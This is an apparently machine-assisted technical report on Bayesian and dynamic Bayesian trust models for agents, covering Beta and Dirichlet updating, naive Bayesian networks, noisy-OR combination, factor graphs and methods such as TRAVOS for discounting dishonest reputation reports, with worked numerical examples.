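# Bayesian Networks and Dynamic Bayesian Models for Evaluating Trust in Groups of Agents

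## What a probabilistic trust model is and how it updates

A probabilistic trust model is a method for one agent, the truster, to estimate how likely another agent, the trustee, is to do what the truster needs. Agents may be people, companies, robots or programs, and a trustee can also be a whole group. The truster keeps a record of the trustee's past behaviour, calculates a probability from it, uses that probability to decide whether to rely on the trustee, and adds the result to the record. Much of the early work concerned online markets and networks of software agents, where buyers and programs constantly deal with strangers and often have no practical recourse if those strangers let them down. Many of these models are Bayesian, meaning that the truster starts with a probability distribution over how reliable the trustee might be and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. When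 a model has many uncertain quantities, a Bayesian network can be used to keep track of which ones affect which.

### Trust as a probability

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quotes a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta that later authors often return to. Gambetta defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent, or a group of agents, will perform some action. He adds that the truster must make its assessment before it can monitor the action, and that the action must affect what the truster does. Teacy, Luck and colleagues, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, adapt this definition for software agents and require only that the action have some influence on the truster's goals. The probability is subjective in that it belongs to the truster and depends on what the truster has seen, so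 two trusters with different observations can hold different probabilities about the same trustee without either being mistaken.

*A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) collects seven definitions of trust, some of which have little to do with probability. One defines trust as a willingness to take a risk, another as a psychological state in which a person accepts being vulnerable. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines it as a belief that the other party will keep its word or reciprocate even when it could gain more by defecting. A probability alone leaves out this incentive to defect, so an agent that fails because it cheats can end up with the same number as one that fails because it is incompetent. That is often tolerable when predicting how the next job will go, but probably not when deciding what to do about the failures.

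Suppose a client regularly commissions short research reports from a team of three software agents. The retriever finds documents, the analyst writes a report from them, and the checker reviews the report for errors before delivery. After each job, the client records the outcome as a success if the work was acceptable and a failure if it was not. The client's trust value for an agent is the probability it assigns to that agent's next outcome being a success. The client ultimately wants a trust value for the whole team, but it is easier to start with one agent, so assume that the client reads the analyst's drafts and grades them separately.

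Suppose also that the analyst in fact writes an acceptable draft nine times in ten. That is its reliability, a fact about the analyst that nobody observes directly. Its reputation is what reporters, here other clients, say about their own experience of it. The trust value is different from both. An analyst that came on the market this morning may have a reliability of 0.9, no reputation at all, and a trust value of 0.5 from a client that knows nothing about it. Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, complained that earlier work either ran trust and reputation together or left it unclear how to get from one to the other. (Their own vocabulary is slightly different again: they use "reputation" for the unknown rate that the truster is trying to estimate.)

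An agent can have a good reputation and still be unreliable. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other favourably and by making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but a buyer who used reputation alone as the trust value would have lost the money. Trust values also apply in only one direction, so the client's trust in the analyst implies nothing about the analyst's trust in the client, as Lim, Kang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World*.

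Marsh's thesis at the University of Stirling was one of the first attempts to give artificial agents a working notion of trust. Marsh described trust values as subjective probabilities but put them on a scale from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1, which he excluded because blind trust involves no consideration of the other agent. Probabilities cannot be negative, and Mui and colleagues later noted that the scheme had problems at its extremes, at zero, and when negative values were combined. By the end of the 1990s, eBay was running a simple +1/−1 rating system, and researchers were proposing formulas for online reputation based on little except intuition. *Ratings in Distributed Systems* (Mui, Mohtashemi and colleagues, 2001) instead used the Beta distribution, a standard part of Bayesian statistics. In June 2002, Jøsang and Ismail presented their Beta reputation system,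 which used the same distribution and also added up feedback from several agents.

### Counting successes and failures

Write θ for the analyst's reliability, the unknown probability that any one draft is acceptable. The client cannot see θ, so it holds a probability distribution over the values θ might take. The distribution it holds before looking at the evidence is the prior, and the one it holds afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. With D for the record of past outcomes,

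p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D).

The term p(D | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of getting exactly this record from an analyst with reliability θ. If the record is success, success, failure, the likelihood is θ · θ · (1 − θ). In general, a record with s successes and f failures has likelihood θ^s (1 − θ)^f, whatever their order.

For the prior the usual choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). That has the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two only adds the exponents:

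θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) · θ^s (1 − θ)^f = θ^(a+s−1) (1 − θ)^(b+f−1).

The denominator p(D) does not depend on θ and only rescales the curve so its total area is one. The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + f. Updating the model only requires adding one to a after each success and one to b after each failure.

The client still needs a single number for the next job. If it knew θ, that number would be θ. Since it does not, it averages θ over the posterior, and the average is the mean of the Beta distribution:

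trust value = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

With α = a + s and β = b + f, the posterior's variance is αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)], and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

For two complete strangers, Mui and colleagues set a = b = 1, which gives a flat prior in which every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Updating this prior with the analyst's record gives the following.

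| Record | Posterior | Trust value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no jobs yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 success | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | Beta(81, 21) | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The last two records have the same share of successes, 80%, but different trust values, because the flat prior acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to each record. These two additions pull the estimate noticeably towards one half when there are ten real jobs, but hardly change it when there are a hundred. The standard deviation after a hundred jobs is a third of what it is after ten. The chance that the analyst's true success rate is below 0.6 falls from about 12% after ten jobs to almost zero after a hundred.

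A client that knows something about the market can start from a different prior. If comparable analysts succeed about 80% of the time, it might choose Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.8 and the weight of ten imaginary jobs. Two failures at the very start would then lower the trust value to 8/12, or 0.67. A client that started from the flat prior would drop to 0.25 after the same two failures. Both reactions are valid because the clients began with different opinions about analysts in general, and a long enough record brings their trust values close together.

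Mui and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent trials, to calculate how many jobs a client needs to observe to estimate θ reliably. The observed share of successes lies within ε of θ, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of jobs reaches ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). To come within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the client needs 185 jobs, and to come within 0.05 it needs 738. These figures are pessimistic because the bound has to hold for every possible θ. For an agent whose rate is near 0.8, about 250 jobs would be enough to come within 0.05. Most clients will never have that many jobs with one supplier, which is a large part of why they turn to other people's reports.

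Many outcomes fall between success and failure. Jøsang and Ismail let the truster record a half-satisfactory draft as half a success and half a failure, but ten such drafts then produce the same record as five excellent and five terrible ones. In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, Jøsang and Haller (2007) keep a separate count for each grade. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to k possible outcomes, with one parameter per outcome, and each observation still adds one to the parameter for the grade that occurred. The probability that the next job gets a particular grade is that grade's parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Jøsang and Haller start each parameter at 2/k, so that the prior always weighs as much as two observations. On a five-grade scale, five drafts at the bottom and five at the top then give a probability of 0.45 to each extreme, while ten average drafts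 give 0.87 to the middle grade. A single-number score would be 0.5 for both records, but a client that must avoid terrible drafts would want to tell them apart. If every parameter instead started at 1, by analogy with the flat Beta, then on a 100-grade scale an agent that had earned the same grade 100 times in a row would still have only about an even chance of earning it again.

### From a trust value to a decision

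A trust value of 0.75 does not settle whether to hire the analyst. That depends on what is at stake. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the trust value, G the client's net gain from an acceptable draft and L its net loss from an unacceptable one. If turning the analyst down is worth nothing either way, the client should hire when

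p · G > (1 − p) · L, or equivalently when p > L / (G + L).

Say an acceptable draft is worth 80 to the client after paying the fee, and a bad one costs it 120 in fees and repairs. The break-even trust value is 120/200, or 0.6. At a trust value of 0.75, the expected gain is 60 − 30 = 30, so the client hires. If a bad draft cost 320 instead, the break-even value would be 0.8, and the client should decline even with the hundred-job record.

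Marsh traces a version of this rule, which is older than the software, to the psychologist Morton Deutsch. Deutsch proposed that a person makes a trusting choice when the probable gain exceeds the probable loss plus a constant, a "security level" that differs from person to person. In the example, a client that requires a margin of 35 would turn the analyst down at 0.75 and hire it at 0.79. The constant can also stand for what the client would earn from its best alternative, such as writing the report itself.

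A client can sometimes expect to gain more by hiring a less trusted agent. A rival analyst with a trust value of 0.9 that charges 50 more would bring the client 30 on a good draft and lose it 170 on a bad one. The expected gain is 10, which is less than the client can expect from the less reliable analyst. Teacy and colleagues therefore measure their trust model's accuracy by how closely it predicts the truster's expected utility.

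For a single job, this calculation depends only on the mean of the posterior, not its standard deviation. This holds even for a risk-averse client, because a single job has only two possible results and p determines their probabilities. The standard deviation matters when the client can change its choice of agent later. One more failure lowers the posterior mean from 0.75 to 0.69 for the analyst with ten previous jobs, but only from 0.794 to 0.786 for the analyst with a hundred. The client therefore learns much more from a trial job with a little-known agent, and commissioning one can be worth a small expected loss if plenty of work will follow.

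### Drawing the model as a network

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is an uncertain quantity. Each node also has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

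The Beta count is a small network of this kind. It has one node for the analyst's reliability, θ, and one node for the outcome of each job. The only arrows run from θ to each outcome. The reliability node has the flat prior, and each outcome is a success with probability θ.

The missing arrows express most of the model's assumptions. No arrow connects the outcomes of job 1 and job 2, so the model assumes they are conditionally independent given θ. For someone who already knew θ, the first outcome would not help predict the second. The client does not know θ, so the first outcome is evidence about θ and therefore helps predict the second. The client gives job 2 a probability of success of one half before any work, and two thirds after job 1 succeeds.

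The graph is useful only when there is more than one unknown quantity, for instance when the quality of the retriever's documents affects the analyst's draft. A full probability table for ten yes-or-no quantities has 1,023 independent entries, while a network over the same ten needs at most 40 if no quantity has more than two parents. The network needs fewer numbers because the modeller leaves out arrows, and wrongly omitting one makes the answers wrong however much data the client collects.

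A dynamic Bayesian network repeats a graph of this sort at each time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. The single θ at the top becomes a row of nodes for the analyst's reliability this week, next week and the week after, with an arrow from each to the following one. Each week's reliability also has an arrow to that week's outcome below it, but there are still no arrows between outcomes. The modeller must now also specify how reliability changes from week to week. For example, the analyst might keep its current reliability with probability 0.95 and otherwise get a new one, as it might after a software update. The graph has no arrow from the first week's reliability to the third's because the model assumes that the first affects the third only through the second.

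The client then estimates the latest reliability from all the outcomes so far, which is called filtering. Liu shows that the simple count is a special case of filtering. If the rule for the horizontal arrows is that reliability never changes, the separate reliabilities become a single θ, and with a Beta prior the client only needs to add up successes and failures.

### What the simple count assumes

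The Beta count gives the right probability, relative to the client's prior, when five things are true.

- Behaviour is fixed. The analyst has one reliability, the same on its first job as on its hundredth, so two failures count equally whether they came last week or two years ago.
- Outcomes are independent given that reliability. A failure on one job makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely than θ alone implies.
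- The records are honest. Each success in the file really was a success, each failure really was a failure, and nobody has left a job out or invented one.
- There is one kind of task. The jobs in the count, and the job the client is about to commission, are similar enough for a single θ to cover them all.
- The client assesses one agent at a time. The analyst's count contains only the analyst's own outcomes, and nothing the client learns about the retriever or the checker changes it.

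## Building the network: aspects, contexts and links between agents

The Beta count assumes that all jobs are of one kind and that the client assesses one agent at a time. A Bayesian network can relax either assumption, but each needs a different graph, though both are called a "Bayesian network trust model". An aspect network describes a single trustee, with nodes for the kind of task it had, how quickly it worked and whether the result was acceptable. The client could use one to find out whether its analyst does better on finance than on medicine. In an agent network, the nodes are agents and the arrows show who trusts whom, so the client could use it to judge an analyst that it knows only through other agents.

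### Several aspects of one trustee

Wang and Vassileva's *Bayesian Network-Based Trust Model* (2003) presents an aspect network for file sharing, where software agents download files from one another. Each agent keeps a separate small network for every file provider it has dealt with. The root node, T, records whether a download was satisfying. Three leaf nodes record the file type (music, movie, document, image or software), the download speed (fast, medium or slow) and the file quality (high, medium or low). Arrows run from T to each leaf but not between leaves, which makes this a naive Bayesian network.

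The probability at the root is the share of downloads that were satisfying. Each leaf has a conditional probability table with one column for satisfying downloads and one for unsatisfying ones. For example, the entry for music in the satisfying column is the share of satisfying downloads that were music files. After each download, the agent adds one to the relevant counts and recalculates the probabilities. The agent counts a download as satisfying if a weighted average of its satisfaction with the speed and with the quality reaches a threshold. Each agent sets its own weights and threshold.

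Suppose an agent has made 20 downloads from one provider, of which 12 were satisfying.

| | Among 12 satisfying | Among 8 unsatisfying |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 9 (0.75) | 2 (0.25) |
| High quality | 10 (0.83) | 2 (0.25) |

To get its trust in the provider for high-quality music, the agent multiplies down each column, starting from the root. The satisfying column gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.375, and the unsatisfying one gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.025. The probability of satisfaction is then 0.375/(0.375 + 0.025), or 0.94. The design is attractive mainly because the agent needs no separate count for high-quality music and can calculate its trust for any other combination from the same tables.

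The tables are estimated without a prior, so a single zero can override all the other evidence. Suppose one of the eight unsatisfying downloads was an image and none of the satisfying ones were. The model then gives every image from this provider a trust value of exactly 0, whatever its quality, because of one bad download. If the agent had never downloaded an image, the formula would give zero divided by zero. Applying the Dirichlet prior from the previous section to each column of each table fixes both problems. *aHUGIN*, which describes an early system for learning such tables from data, treats an expert's initial probabilities the same way, as counts from an imaginary sample. With one imaginary download added for every possible value, the trust value for a high-quality image rises from 0 to 0.60, while the value for high-quality music falls only from 0.94 to 0.91.

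I would worry more about the quality node, and pseudo-counts do nothing for it.

The agent knows the file type before it downloads but learns the quality only afterwards, so it cannot use the 0.94 when choosing a provider. Given only the file type, the trust value is 0.82, the proportion of music downloads that were satisfying (9 of 11). The probability of satisfaction given high quality is the chance that the agent will be satisfied if the file turns out to be good, but Wang and Vassileva interpret it as trust in the provider to supply high-quality files. A provider that sent one excellent file and nineteen poor ones would score 1.0 on this measure if the excellent file was satisfying. An agent that wants good music files needs the probability of high quality given music, which is 0.73 according to the same tables.

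Satisfaction is calculated partly from quality, so the two are partly linked by definition. This breaks the assumption that the leaves are independent given T. If a high-quality download was unsatisfying, it was probably slow, because speed is the only other input to the score. A graph that followed the order of events would run from file type to speed and quality, and from those to satisfaction. The agent can calculate satisfaction from its own formula, so this graph would need 20 learned numbers, compared with 17 for the original.

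Wang and Vassileva tested their model in a simulation with 40 agents, 10 file providers and 1,000 interactions, averaged over ten runs. Agents with Bayesian networks made a slightly higher share of successful recommendations than agents that kept one general trust value per provider. A second experiment measured successful downloads, with and without the exchange of recommendations. Exchanging recommendations improved downloads more than using the networks did. Among agents that relied only on their own experience, those with networks were slightly ahead for most of the run but finished behind those without.

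Wang and Vassileva suggest that the networks were imprecise because the agents had too little experience. This is plausible, since forty agents and ten providers make 400 pairs, and each agent had an average of only 2.5 interactions with each provider from which to learn 17 numbers. Repeat interactions can be even rarer in real markets. Wang and Vassileva cite a study of eBay by Resnick and Zeckhauser in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other only once in five months.

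*Bayesian Network Based Trust Management* (Wang, Cahill and colleagues, 2006) instead puts other buyers' opinions of a seller at the leaves and the deciding buyer's own trust value for that seller at the root. It uses a separate network for each of three results: the seller ships the goods as described, ships something worse, or ships nothing. Each opinion falls into one of 20 intervals, so every leaf needs a table of 400 entries. In a simulation with only honest buyers, the network's estimates for one seller differed from the buyer's own trust value by 0.024 on average. But each buyer in that simulation could make up to 8,000 purchases, while agents in the 2003 simulation averaged 25 downloads each.

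### Agents linked by trust

In an agent network, several reporters may point to the same trustee, and a full table would need a probability for every combination of their values. Ten binary reporters would require 1,024 entries. The usual shortcut is the leaky noisy-OR rule, which treats each parent as a cause that could produce the effect by itself. The effect is absent only if every cause fails. A leak probability covers the causes the modeller left out.

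Suppose the client is considering a new analyst. Its own impression supplies a leak of 0.1, and two reporters vouch for the analyst through links of strength 0.6 and 0.5. If both links are active, meaning that both reporters are reliable, the chances of failure multiply:

1 − (1 − 0.1) · (1 − 0.6) · (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

If only the stronger link were active, the result would be 0.64. If the client thinks the reporters are independently reliable with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, it first multiplies each link by its reporter's probability and gets 0.65.

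The 0.6 and 0.5 are the strengths of the links alone. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020) follows this convention when it uses the rule for medical diagnosis. Henrion, in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, instead asks an expert how likely the effect is when only one of the listed causes is present. That answer already includes the leak, so Henrion's formula divides it out, and the same three numbers give 0.78. The teaching slides *Building Decision Models* describe the two conventions as mathematically equivalent, but each requires a different question. A client that asked Henrion's question but used the simple product would count its own first impression three times.

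Henrion tried the noisy-OR rule on a network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. For one symptom with three possible causes, five noisy-OR numbers reproduced, to within 0.15, 18 probabilities that a plant pathologist had assessed directly. The rule fits this problem because waterlogging, cold and infection can each damage a root on its own, but it is much less obvious that recommendations act independently in this way.

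*Modeling and Evaluation of Trusts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Guo, 2007) uses the noisy-OR rule to combine trust passed along chains of agents. It separates functional trust, which concerns how well an agent does the job, from referral trust, which concerns how well it recommends others. The truster asks its acquaintances about the target, they ask theirs, and the answers form a graph of who trusts whom. Guo splits this graph into separate chains from truster to target and calculates trust along each one. If the truster's trust in a reporter is 0.8 and the reporter's trust in the next agent is 0.7, the truster's trust in that agent is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, where 0.5 is the value used if the reporter is unreliable. The noisy-OR rule then combines the results from all the chains, with the truster's direct trust in the target as the leak.

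In Guo's worked example, direct trust of 0.3 becomes 0.86 after five chains of recommendations. Part of that rise is double counting. Only four reporters had dealt with the target themselves, so at least two of the five chains must end in the same reporter, whose experience is counted twice as if it were independent evidence. The more serious problem is that the rule treats a poor rating as a weak reason for trust, when it is a reason for distrust. With a leak of 0.1, ten fully reliable reporters who each put an agent's success rate at 0.2 would produce a trust value of 0.72 by Guo's formula. The rule would make sense for ten retrievers searching independently for one document, where a single success is enough, but it makes little sense for combining ten opinions about one retriever.

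The method nevertheless did better in Guo's simulations. With 200 providers of varying quality and truthful reporters, agents using it had a total utility of 195 at the tenth interaction, compared with 35 for those using a model by Mui. But an agent choosing among providers only needs to rank them correctly, so inflated trust values can still lead to good choices. Inflated values would do more harm to a client deciding whether to hire anyone at all.

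### Cycles and factor graphs

Agents often rate each other, which puts arrows in both directions between them. A Bayesian network can't contain such a loop, because its multiplication rule then no longer gives valid probabilities. Suppose the retriever and the analyst are each reliable with probability 0.9 if the other is, and with probability 0.2 if the other is not. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities gives 0.81 for both reliable, 0.02 for each of the two mixed cases and 0.64 for neither. These add up to 1.49 instead of 1. Guo therefore says that only each separate chain is a Bayesian network, not the whole trust graph.

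The modeller can keep mutual ratings from causing a cycle by giving every rating its own node, with arrows into it from the reliability of the agent that gave it and the reliability of the agent it concerns. No arrow then leads back to an agent. The alternative is a factor graph, which has no arrows. It has a node for each unknown quantity, and factor nodes that each connect several unknowns and assign a weight to each combination of their values. The probability of a complete combination is the product of its weights divided by the sum of these products over all combinations. Dividing the four products above by 1.49 would give a valid distribution, but the probability that the retriever is reliable when the analyst is would then be 0.98 instead of 0.9. The weights in a factor graph are not conditional probabilities, so a client cannot fill them in directly from its counts.

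Manoel and Vicente (2012), in *Statistical mechanics of reputation systems in autonomous networks*, built a factor graph for a community whose members rate each other. Each agent is reliable or unreliable, and each rating is positive or negative. Apart from random noise, reliable agents rate honestly, while unreliable ones praise each other and condemn everyone else. Mutual praise is therefore weak evidence of reliability. If 80% of agents are reliable and 90% of ratings are unaffected by noise, the probability that an agent is reliable rises only from 0.80 to 0.92 when it and another agent praise each other. The ratings would look identical if every agent switched type, so the prior belief that most agents are reliable is needed to tell which group is honest.

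Manoel and Vicente calculate the probabilities with belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange summaries of what the rest of the graph implies. The result is exact when the graph has no loops and usually a good approximation when its loops are long. In 3,000 simulated communities of 100 agents, each with three neighbours, belief propagation made considerably fewer errors than taking the majority of an agent's ratings. Majority voting can be worse than ignoring the ratings. By Manoel and Vicente's formula, when 70% of agents are reliable and noise leaves 70% of ratings unaffected, majority voting misjudges 38% of agents, whereas calling every agent reliable would misjudge 30%. In some conditions, however, a small error in the assumed noise level noticeably worsened belief propagation's estimates.

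*A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System* (Akbari, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses factor graphs to model robots crossing an intersection without traffic signals. Each robot has a chain of nodes for its planned positions, with factors that favour smooth paths and penalise collisions with obstacles. Other factors connect pairs of robots and cover safe distance, cooperation and transparency. The safe-distance factor imposes no penalty while two robots are far enough apart, then a growing penalty as they come closer. The program then looks for the most probable set of paths for all the robots together. This handles the robots' dependence on each other well, but a penalty for driving too close is not a trust value as defined in this report. It would need checking against outcomes before anyone could read it as a probability of success.

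### Uncertainty about the tables

An ordinary Bayesian network treats a table entry of 0.25 the same whether it came from 2 downloads out of 8 or from 200 out of 800. *Investigation of Variances in Belief Networks* objected that nobody can be certain of such numbers, and that an algorithm should report how uncertain they make its answers. A second-order network does this by keeping a distribution for every table entry, so its answers are also distributions. *SOLBP* (2022) explains that when the records are complete, the table entries follow separate Dirichlet distributions, one for each column of each table.

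For the file provider above, with the flat priors included, the trust value for high-quality music is about 0.91, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.70 to 0.99. Most of the interval's width comes from the two entries based on the eight unsatisfying downloads, so the agent would learn more from a few more failures than from many more successes. As with the Beta count, the width matters only if the agent can change providers later.

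Calculating these distributions exactly is hard in larger networks, so the methods approximate them. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) describes a method for networks without loops that passes along a mean and a variance at each step, and reports that the resulting uncertainty matched the accuracy of the probabilities. Hougen, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, extend the approach to incomplete records, such as those of a client that sometimes forgot to note the quality. They test it by comparing the stated confidence level of its bounds with the level observed in trials. These methods don't protect against a wrong graph. If satisfaction depends on speed and quality together, a naive network can produce a narrow interval that misses the right answer.

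### Sharing evidence between kinds of task

With so little data per agent, it matters whether success at one kind of task counts as evidence about another. Suppose the analyst has written 40 finance reports, 36 of them acceptable, and the client now needs a medical report. Using the Beta update with a flat prior, the client could ignore the finance reports, count them in full, or count each as a tenth of a report.

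| Treatment of the finance jobs | Trust value for the first medical job | After four medical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Counted as a tenth | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Counted in full | 0.88 | 0.80 |

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) calculates trust in an agent separately for each domain. It describes a program that decides what to do when agents built on language models write contradictory claims into a shared memory. The program scores each claim by averaging its recency, the strength of its evidence and the trust its author has earned in that domain. If the scores are nearly equal, it keeps both claims. Trust is the share of the author's claims in the domain that were correct. It starts at 0.5, even in medicine for an agent with an excellent record in coding.

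For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues replace that share with the Wilson lower bound, the bottom of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. An agent with 1 correct claim out of 1 gets 0.21, one with 8 out of 10 gets 0.49, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 0.71. This guards against short lucky streaks. However, the bound is deliberately pessimistic and should not replace the trust value in an expected-utility calculation. If it did, the client with a break-even value of 0.6 would turn down the analyst with ten jobs, although the analyst's posterior mean of 0.75 makes hiring worthwhile.

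Jlassi and colleagues tested the program on rumours, on question answering and on a synthetic set of 3,337 cases. On the synthetic set, 69% of the program's decisions were correct, compared with 59% for a rule that keeps the latest claim. However, the program decided only 58% of cases, while the simpler rule decided 97%. Fixing trust at 0.5 for everyone reduced the program's accuracy to 63% and the share of cases it decided to 33%, so the trust records clearly helped there. The gains in accuracy on the other two sets were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not compare separate records with pooled ones, so their results support keeping trust records but do not show that the records should be separate.

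Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, share evidence according to similarity. Their system helps a central language model choose among answers from several other models, its peers. It converts each question x into a list of numbers φ(x), a vector of length one, and keeps a matrix M for each peer. After each question it updates the matrix by

M ← γM + ηc · φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ,

where c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets the size of the update, and γ, a number below one, fades old evidence. The peer's score for a new question y is φ(y)ᵀMφ(y). An old result therefore counts in proportion to the square of the cosine between the two questions' vectors. At a cosine of 0.9 it has 81% of its full weight, and at 0.1 it has 1%. Strict separation by domain is the special case in which questions from different domains always have a cosine of zero. The score itself is not a probability,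 and a truster would have to convert it into one before weighing gains against losses.

Feng and colleagues trained the system on 2,963 questions in mathematics, document-based question answering and coding, with three peers each specialised in one area. They then changed which peer was reliable. In the most extreme version, the smallest central model's accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. When the history was evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, the four larger central models did 2 to 4 percentage points worse with the memory than without it. On six benchmarks outside the training domains, the memory improved accuracy in 27 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

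Picking a peer by its scores alone, before seeing any answers, gave about 60.7% accuracy on those benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for majority voting and 57.5% for always using the best single peer. Always choosing the peer that turned out to be best on each part would have given 60.8%. Sharing evidence therefore did almost as well as keeping a perfect separate record for each part, although the system also received the correct answers as the test went on, so its evidence did not come only from old domains.

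Neither experiment included agents that tried to exploit the sharing. Like the eBay sellers with the fake painting, a peer could build up a good record on easy questions that resemble the valuable ones. Jlassi and colleagues keep domains separate partly to prevent this. As a result, every honest specialist starts from 0.5 whenever it takes on a new domain.

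## Using reports from other agents

A client that has little or no record with an analyst can ask other clients for theirs. In the simplest method, pooling, each reporter sends its counts of successes and failures, and the client adds them to its own before applying the Beta formula. Suppose the client has seen 8 successes and 2 failures, one reporter sends 30 successes and 10 failures, and another sends 12 successes and 8 failures. The pooled record is 50 successes and 20 failures, so the trust value falls from 0.75 to 0.71 and its standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.05. Jøsang and Ismail's Beta reputation system is based on this sum.

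*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) points out that pooled evidence is as good as first-hand evidence only if the analyst behaves the same way towards every client and every reporter passes on its record accurately. Either condition can fail, since an analyst may work harder for its biggest customer, and a reporter may praise a partner or run down a rival. In the paper's model, TRAVOS, a client therefore asks for reports only when its own record leaves too much doubt. The client's confidence is the posterior probability that the analyst's reliability lies within a chosen margin of the trust value. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.58 after 8 successes and 2 failures, and 0.99 after 80 successes and 20 failures.

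A single liar can ruin a pooled record. Suppose honest reporters send 100 true outcomes for a bad analyst, 20 successes and 80 failures, which give a trust value of 0.21. If another reporter then invents one million successes, the trust value rises to 0.99992. It would exceed 0.9999 even if 99 of the 100 true outcomes were failures. Just 101 invented successes would make this analyst look worth hiring to the client with a break-even value of 0.6.

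Jøsang and Ismail's system includes a partial defence, which is to discount each report by the client's trust in the reporter. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, write the rule in a convenient form. If t is the trust in the reporter, a report of s successes and f failures counts as

s′ = 2ts / [(1 − t)(s + f) + 2]

successes, and the same formula with f on top gives the failures. However many jobs the reporter claims, the discounted total stays below 2t/(1 − t). That limit is 2 jobs at t = 0.5 and 18 at t = 0.9, so the million invented successes would do little harm. But the client still has to get t from somewhere. Jøsang and Ismail suggest the reporter's own reputation, and an excellent analyst may be a dishonest judge of its competitors.

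### Discarding outliers

One way to find liars is to look for reports that disagree with the rest. In 2004, Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added such a filter to the Beta reputation system. It turns each reporter's counts into a Beta distribution and marks off a range, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile. It then pools all the reports and discards any reporter whose range does not contain the pooled trust value.

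The filter assumes that a clear majority of the evidence is honest. Suppose half the reporters honestly say that every job succeeded, and the other half, equally experienced, lie and say that every job failed. The pooled value is 0.5. With three jobs each, every reporter's range includes 0.5, so the filter keeps them all. With eight jobs each, the honest reporters' range starts at 0.60 and the liars' range ends at 0.40, so the filter discards everybody. Zhang and colleagues saw the filter get worse with more evidence in a simulated market where half the buyers lied. Over 120 days, the share of honest buyers it labelled dishonest climbed towards 100%.

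The filter can also reject honest reporters because they have too little experience. If a seller has 500 successes and no failures, its pooled trust value is 0.998. A reporter that has seen three successes and no failures has a range that ends at 0.9975, so the filter rejects its report even though it agrees with all the others. The test is at fault because it checks only whether the pooled value falls within the range that the reporter's few jobs can support, and ignores whether the two records conflict.

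### Judging reporters by their record

TRAVOS checks each reporter's earlier reports against what then happened to the client. Because it does not compare reporters with each other, it can work even when most of them lie. The calculation has four steps.

1. The client works out the trust value that the new report implies and finds which interval it falls in, say one of five equal intervals from 0 to 1.
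2. It looks up every earlier occasion when this reporter gave an opinion in the same interval, about any agent, and the client then dealt with that agent. It counts the successes and failures that followed and forms a Beta distribution from them.
3. The share of that distribution lying inside the interval is ρ, the estimated probability that the report is accurate.
4. It moves the report's mean E and standard deviation σ towards those of the flat prior, which are 0.5 and 0.289:

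   E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

   σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

The client then finds the Beta distribution with this new mean and standard deviation, subtracts the prior's one success and one failure, and pools the remaining counts. The table below applies these steps to a modest report and an absurd one, both of which fall in the top interval, from 0.8 to 1.

| What followed earlier reports in the top interval | ρ | "90 successes, 10 failures" counts as | "1,000,000 successes" counts as |
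|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.20 | 0.9 successes, 0.4 failures | 1.1 successes, 0.4 failures |
| 9 successes in 10 jobs | 0.68 | 8.9 successes, 2.0 failures | 11.3 successes, 1.4 failures |
| 90 successes in 100 jobs | 0.995 | 84 successes, 9.5 failures | about 1,200 successes, 2 failures |

Adjusting the standard deviation rather than the counts limits the influence of a huge report, because very large counts produce a tiny standard deviation, and even slight doubt about the reporter makes it much larger. However, the bottom row shows that a reporter that tells the truth a hundred times can still outweigh all the other reporters with one lie.

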